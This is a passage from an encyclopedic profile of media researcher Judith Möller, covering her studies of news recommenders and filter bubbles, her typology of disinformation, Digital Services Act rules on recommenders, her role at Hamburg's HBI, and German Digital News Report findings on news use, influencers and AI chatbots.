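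Readers also grew tired of a topic in the short term. Choosing it at every opportunity in the past hour, rather than never, lowered the odds of choosing it again by 17 per cent, although readers who had often chosen it over the previous three days were much more likely to choose it again. Past clicks predicted choices of political news and stated interests did not, while the reverse was true for sport. According to the abstract, economic news followed the same pattern as sport, but in the detailed results past clicks predicted choices of economic news too.

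People who used their own settings or the topic-based recommender read a less varied mix of topics than the other two groups, which is the result most relevant to filter bubbles. The recommender based on similar articles did not have this effect. This fits Möller's earlier argument that designs differ, but it also shows that one ordinary design can narrow what people read within two weeks, at least compared with a random selection. Few news sites offer a random selection, so it remains unclear how these recommenders compare with human editors.

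Among participants who could control the settings, those with broad interests read more varied news than those with narrow interests. In the other groups, breadth of interest made no detectable difference. The group with control had only 42 people, so this result needs repeating. How varied participants thought the site was had practically no correlation with the variety of topics they saw (0.02) or chose (-0.01).

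### Seven types of false and misleading information

In 2020 Möller turned from the selection of news to its accuracy. A committee of the German state media authorities commissioned a report from her, her Amsterdam colleague Michael Hameleers and Frederik Ferreau, a media lawyer in Cologne. Their report, *Types of disinformation and misinformation*, distinguished the types by how far the content departs from the truth and by what the sender intends.

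| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate reporting | A journalist in a hurry gives footage the wrong date |
| Unintentionally misleading content | Someone quotes an expert who is mistaken |
| Intentional decontextualisation | Real videos of empty hospitals, used to cast doubt on the pandemic |
| Intentional false information | Manipulated graphs about climate change |
| Manipulative political advertising | The Brexit campaign bus and its claim of £350 million a week |
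| Pseudo-journalism | Websites that imitate established news brands |
| Propaganda | A Russian broadcaster's false report in 2016 about the alleged rape of "Lisa" |

The order matters for regulation because the most dangerous material is not always the least true. The hospital videos were genuine, which made the false conclusion easier to believe. A rule against false statements would not cover them, and a broader rule that did could also cover honest mistakes and legitimate opinion.

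Möller and colleagues preferred transparency to removing content. They recommended labelling paid political advertisements, keeping the labels in place when users share the advertisements, and telling people why a campaign targeted them. They wanted to bar political parties and state authorities from using social bots, which are automated accounts that pose as people. They thought platforms should have to follow fair procedures when penalising disinformation, but that the state should not tell them which content to penalise. One of their few proposals for removal would give platforms 24 hours after a complaint to delete or block content that obviously imitates a news brand.

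The committee responded with its own position paper. Henrich (2020) writes in *State media authorities publish disinformation report* that the committee agreed on procedures and transparency, and added that not every piece of misinformation needs a regulator's attention.

The scheme's weak point is that it relies on intention, which outsiders can rarely observe. Someone may invent a graph to deceive, and thousands of others may share it because they believe it. Möller and colleagues also acknowledged that nobody could measure how widely disinformation spread on platforms, partly because the companies refused to release data. *Diversity in news recommender systems* (Bernstein, de Vreese and colleagues, 2021), written by 22 researchers including Möller, proposed a "safe harbor" for academic research with industry data as a remedy for this kind of problem.

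### Recommenders in the Digital Services Act

In December 2020 the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act, a law on the responsibilities of online platforms. Article 29 covered recommenders on platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to the draft text in ARTICLE 19's *Digital Services Act* (2021), these platforms would have to list in their terms and conditions the main criteria they use to rank content and explain how users can change them. They would also have to offer at least one option without profiling, the automated use of personal data to predict a person's interests or behaviour.

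In *Regulation of news recommenders in the Digital Services Act* (2021), Helberger, van Drunen and two colleagues, including Möller, examined what a provision of the act could do about the effects of recommenders on users and society. They argued that recommenders matter well beyond any single website because they are "the engines behind the internet's knowledge infrastructure" (quoted from an extract in the DSA Observatory's *News Recommenders in the DSA*). They discussed the provision as a way to strengthen users against platforms, and their subtitle compares the two to David and Goliath.

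The EU adopted the law in 2022 and divided these duties between two articles. Under Article 27, the duty to explain the main criteria now covers online platforms more generally (Reviglio and Fabbri, 2024). Platforms that offer several ways of ranking must also let users switch between them at any time. Article 38 requires very large platforms to offer an option without profiling, which the draft had mentioned only in its sentence on terms and conditions. Campaigners had also wanted the largest platforms to be made to admit recommenders from other providers, according to the DSA Observatory's *Reclaiming the Algorithm*, but the law does not require this.

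A feed without profiling is not necessarily diverse, because a platform could comply by showing everyone the most popular posts. The click study, published a few months after the article, also suggests that choice mainly benefits people who already have broad interests, and that those with a narrow selection may not notice any reason to switch. It tested a small news website, so social media users may behave differently.

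Users must also be able to find the option. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte (2025), a German civil rights organisation, invoked both articles in a complaint against Meta and stressed that the law requires the choice to be "directly and easily accessible".

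## Professor and institute director in Hamburg, since 2023

In February 2023 Möller moved from Amsterdam to Hamburg, where she holds a joint professorship at the Universität Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute for Media Research (HBI). She teaches at the university's Institute for Journalism and Communication Studies and does research at the HBI, where she was a fellow in 2017. She succeeded Uwe Hasebrink, who had retired in October 2021, according to the HBI's *Judith Möller New Professor at the Universität Hamburg and the Leibniz Institute* (2022).

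Some English versions of her title are misleading. In German, her chair covers media use and "gesellschaftliche Medienwirkungen", the effects of media on society. Several announcements translate the second part as "Social Media Effects", which wrongly suggests that she studies only platforms such as Facebook and TikTok. Her current profile at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research, *Prof. Dr. Judith Möller*, correctly uses "social effects of media".

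### The institute and its expansion

The broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk and the University of Hamburg founded the HBI in 1950 to study radio and television. It is an independent foundation and has belonged to the Leibniz Association, a group of German research institutes outside the universities, since 2019. The federal and state governments jointly fund its core budget.

The institute combines communication research with law and has a central professorship for each. Möller knew this combination from Amsterdam, where the Personalised Communication group had brought ASCoR and IViR together. The HBI is fairly small. The Wissenschaftsrat, which advises German governments on science, reported in its *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf strategische Erweiterung des Leibniz-Instituts für Medienforschung* (2024) that the institute had 39 researchers at the end of 2023, 24 of them paid with temporary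 project money. The council considered this share rather high, since project money was also paying for basic research and left some staff overworked.

Möller's professorship did not automatically give her a seat on the institute's board. In 2024 the board had two members, the director Wolfgang Schulz and the managing director Kristina Hein. The HBI planned to add its other full professors as it grew, and the council supported this. The trustees appointed Möller on 20 January 2025, and she joined Schulz and Hein on the board in March. Her English profile uses both "Scientific Director" and "Research Director", probably for the same German title, "wissenschaftliche Direktorin".

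She joined the board as the institute was preparing to expand. In November 2024 the Joint Science Conference, in which federal and state ministers decide on research funding, granted the HBI an additional 10.3 million euros for 2026 to 2029. From 2030 its annual core budget will rise permanently by 3.3 million euros, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *HBI Receives Extensive Funding from Federal And State Governments*. For comparison, the institute received about 2.05 million euros from the federal and state governments in 2023.

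The money funds research on automation and AI, including social media platforms, bots, search engines and recommenders. The HBI wants to add computer science to communication research and law to study how these systems work, how people use them and what rules apply. The Amsterdam group had needed outside help for this, such as the research engineer from the eScience Center.

The HBI applied for almost 30 full-time posts by 2029, about as many as its core budget paid for in 2023. The application included a full professorship in computer science and a junior one in communication research, both shared with the university. The holder of the junior post would coordinate the institute's work with politicians, the media and the public. The plans include "clinics", in which researchers and practitioners spend a few days on one specific problem, and "research sprints", which run for weeks or months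 and start from a broad topic.

The HBI also wants to expand its systematic recording of social media. The Wissenschaftsrat urged the institute to make the data easily available to outside researchers, free of charge if possible. The council rated the application excellent overall and ranked it first of two. The other application came from a centre for agricultural landscape research.

The new funding began only in 2026, when the institute planned to fill about 13 of the posts, so it is too early to judge the results. The HBI's recent publications include research with and about AI. Wiedemann, Liebig and Kleinen-von Königslöw used AI to analyse how 14 leading German news outlets covered arms deliveries to Ukraine. Their study measured the diversity of viewpoints, which Möller's 2018 simulation of recommenders had not done. Frey, Puschmann and colleagues tested whether AI can assess the quality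 of online discussions. Möller's profile lists both studies under her works, but she is not an author of either, and the institute does not attribute them to the expansion.

### How people in Germany get their news

In Hamburg, Möller has co-written several German editions of the Reuters Institute Digital News Report. The Reuters Institute in Oxford coordinates this annual survey, which now covers 48 countries with about 2,000 respondents in each. The HBI has been responsible for the German part since 2013. Möller is the last of four authors on the 2025 and 2026 editions, with Julia Behre, Sascha Hölig and Ezra Stöwing.

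The polling firm YouGov surveyed 2,001 people in Germany between 9 and 22 January 2026 for the latest edition. Hölig, Behre and colleagues (2026) describe the sample in *Reuters Institute Digital News Report 2026* as representative of adults who use the internet, though online panels may include too many keen internet users. The survey can show changes in the population from year to year, but unlike Möller's doctoral panel, it does not follow the same individuals over time.

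| Adults online in Germany | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely interested in news | 55% | 51% |
| Avoid news at least occasionally | 71% | 72% |
| Get news on social media weekly | 33% | 36% |
| Use AI chatbots for news weekly | 4% | 5% |
| Think most news can usually be trusted | 45% | 46% |

The differences of one percentage point are too small to show a trend, but the drop in interest is probably real. Interest in news is not the same as use, and in 2026, 90 per cent still came across news more than once a week.

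The University of Hamburg lists news fatigue among Möller's current research interests. In the 2025 survey, 48 per cent of those who avoided news said it was bad for their mood. Among 18- to 24-year-olds who avoided it, 19 per cent said news did not seem relevant to their lives, and the same share felt they could do nothing with the information, according to the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Trust in News Remains Stable* (2025). Möller had argued in her thesis that political news needs subjects and a style that mean something to young people. The figures suggest that this might help some of them, but that irrelevance is not the main reason people avoid news.

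Young adults rely on social media for news much more than older people do. In 2026, 60 per cent of 18- to 24-year-olds got news there at least weekly, and for 17 per cent it was their only source. The survey included just 172 people of this age, so the 17 per cent represents about 29 respondents.

The figures for individual platforms are less reliable. After a technical fault, the researchers had to repeat those questions with a separate sample of 1,044 people, who did not answer the rest of the survey. The share of 18- to 24-year-olds using Instagram for news rose from 29 per cent in 2025 to 52 per cent in 2026. This rise may be largely due to the change of sample, and Hölig and colleagues advise caution with these results.

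### Influencers, chatbots and recommendations

The 2026 survey also covered influencers, people with a large online following. Thirteen per cent of respondents had seen or heard content in the past week from influencers who deal mainly with news, and the same share had seen or heard content from influencers who cover news only sometimes. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, the figures were 30 and 28 per cent.

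These influencers rarely replace other sources. Of the 266 people who followed those specialising in news, one in ten said they needed no other source, or little more than 1 per cent of all respondents. The share was 16 per cent among followers aged 25 to 34 (about 12 of 76 people) and 2 per cent among those aged 18 to 24 (one of 51), but both groups were small.

Twenty-nine per cent of respondents thought influencers presented news more entertainingly than traditional media, and a quarter found them easier to understand. Only 11 per cent considered them more trustworthy.

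Just 5 per cent had used an AI chatbot for news in the past week. About half of these users had asked a follow-up question about a news topic, and roughly a quarter each had asked for a simpler explanation, a summary, or help with finding or judging a source. Among those who clicked on a chatbot's sources, 42 per cent did so to check whether the news was correct. The sample included only 99 chatbot users, so the figures for this group could easily be off by ten percentage points.

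The 5 per cent figure also leaves out much of people's contact with AI. Hölig and colleagues point out that search engines now display AI-written answers so prominently that hardly anyone online can avoid them. Someone who reads such an answer about an election may not count that as using a chatbot for news.

News recommenders, the subject of Möller's Amsterdam research, reach far more people than chatbots do. About 24 per cent of respondents got news at least weekly from suggestions in the Google app or the Chrome browser, and 17 per cent used Google News. But 35 per cent went directly to a news site or app, so Google's selection is often one of several routes to the news. The survey did not record which articles people saw, so it cannot show whether the suggestions narrowed the range of news they saw.

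Another result relates to Möller's idea of a "spiral of noise", in which a small group online seems much larger than it is. Only 9 per cent of respondents regularly commented on news on social media, but 25 per cent regularly read the comments there. People who placed themselves towards the far left or right liked, shared and commented more than those in the centre. Readers may therefore misjudge what most people think, even if no recommendation algorithm favours extreme views.

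Respondents were also sceptical about AI in journalism. In 2025, 54 per cent felt uncomfortable with news produced mainly by AI, and respondents showed little interest in news personalised with AI. A year later, 13 per cent said they could usually trust chatbots' answers. The share was the same for news on social media and 24 per cent for news found through search engines. These answers measure attitudes, and people may still use a service they distrust if it is convenient.

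The state media authorities and the public broadcasters ARD and ZDF support the German study, which also includes questions about public broadcasting. This could be a conflict of interest, although YouGov collects the answers and the Reuters Institute coordinates the survey.

### Can social media decide an election?

Möller still advises regulators, and the bodies that invite her to their meetings include the European association of media regulators and the Swiss Federal Media Commission. She also explains research to journalists. On 8 January 2025, about six weeks before an early German election, she spoke at an online press briefing with the political scientist Andreas Jungherr and the communication researcher Philipp Müller. (The transcript, Science Media Center Germany's *Wirkung sozialer Medien im Wahlkampf*, has 2024 on its cover, but the speakers discuss the 2025 election and an announcement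 that Meta had made the day before.)

Möller said that social media account for only a very small part of how people vote. She declined to give a percentage, because people's upbringing, education, experiences and conversations influence both their vote and their choice of media. The same difficulty had limited her doctoral research.

She also said that the media affect opinions most on subjects people know little about, and hardly affect values at all. They can also change which subjects a campaign is about, and a debate about ecology, for example, helps the Greens. But she thought three months of campaigning was too short to change someone's basic political outlook.

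According to Möller, parties on social media mainly reach people who already support them. Advertising aimed at personality types, which caused alarm after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, has turned out to have rather small effects. Parties still use targeted advertising because it reaches likely voters efficiently. Social media also let politicians speak to the public without journalists who could ask questions or check their claims.

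When a journalist asked whether the media should ignore social media, Möller did not recommend it. She cited the 2024 Digital News Report, in which 9 per cent of respondents used X and 5 per cent used it for news. A post on X therefore has a limited audience until other media repeat it, but she left newsrooms to decide whether to repeat such posts. She added that a few percentage points can decide an election, so even a small effect may matter.

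Möller was also asked how a little-known candidate could have won the first round of Romania's presidential election in late 2024 after a strong TikTok campaign. She said she was no expert on Romania, but suggested that social media can help an ignored group recognise its size and grow. She doubted that advertising alone could create such support if the message did not already appeal to people. This matches her earlier account of fringe movements, but she offered no evidence that it explained the Romanian result.

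Müller was more worried about effects that build up over time. He said researchers find it much easier to test single posts than the effect of hundreds a day over weeks or months. A single post may affect each person differently, but constant exposure to similar messages could push many people in the same direction. He thought this helped the far right, which was especially active on social media. He also expected today's young adults to keep getting their news there as they grow older.

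Möller also described media effects as cumulative, so the disagreement is partly about which period to consider. If most studies test brief exposure, their results apply more to a single campaign than to ten years of daily use. Müller did not measure the long-term effect either, and his explanation for the far right's success remains a hypothesis. Jungherr agreed with Möller that direct effects are small, but stressed that digital media have changed how parties campaign, which researchers would miss by looking for extra percentage points.

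Möller said that the Digital Services Act should give researchers better access to platform data, but that the early election had come too soon for them to use it. She expected to be able to say more some months after the vote, though never exactly how much social media had contributed.

### AI and disinformation

In *Desinformation und KI*, her slides for a talk on disinformation, Möller (2024) distinguished whether AI makes false messages more persuasive from whether it helps them spread. A convincing fake video may have little influence if hardly anyone sees it, and even a crude one may reach millions.

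Möller noted that platforms design their recommenders to attract and keep users so they can sell advertising. Disinformation is often appealing and spreads well, which should give it an advantage, but she added that platforms systematically filter it out. The protection this gives depends on what the companies choose to filter and how well they do it.

Ten months later, Meta announced that it would stop using professional fact-checkers in the United States and rely on notes written by users instead. At the briefing, Jungherr argued that this was not necessarily worse and that Meta should publish data so that researchers could compare the two methods. Müller expected the quality of debate to suffer.

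Möller worried about who would keep taking part as Meta cut back moderation. She said that when the tone on a platform becomes toxic, some groups withdraw more than others, and the range of opinions shrinks. Even a recommender designed for diversity cannot make up for this, because it can only select from what people post.
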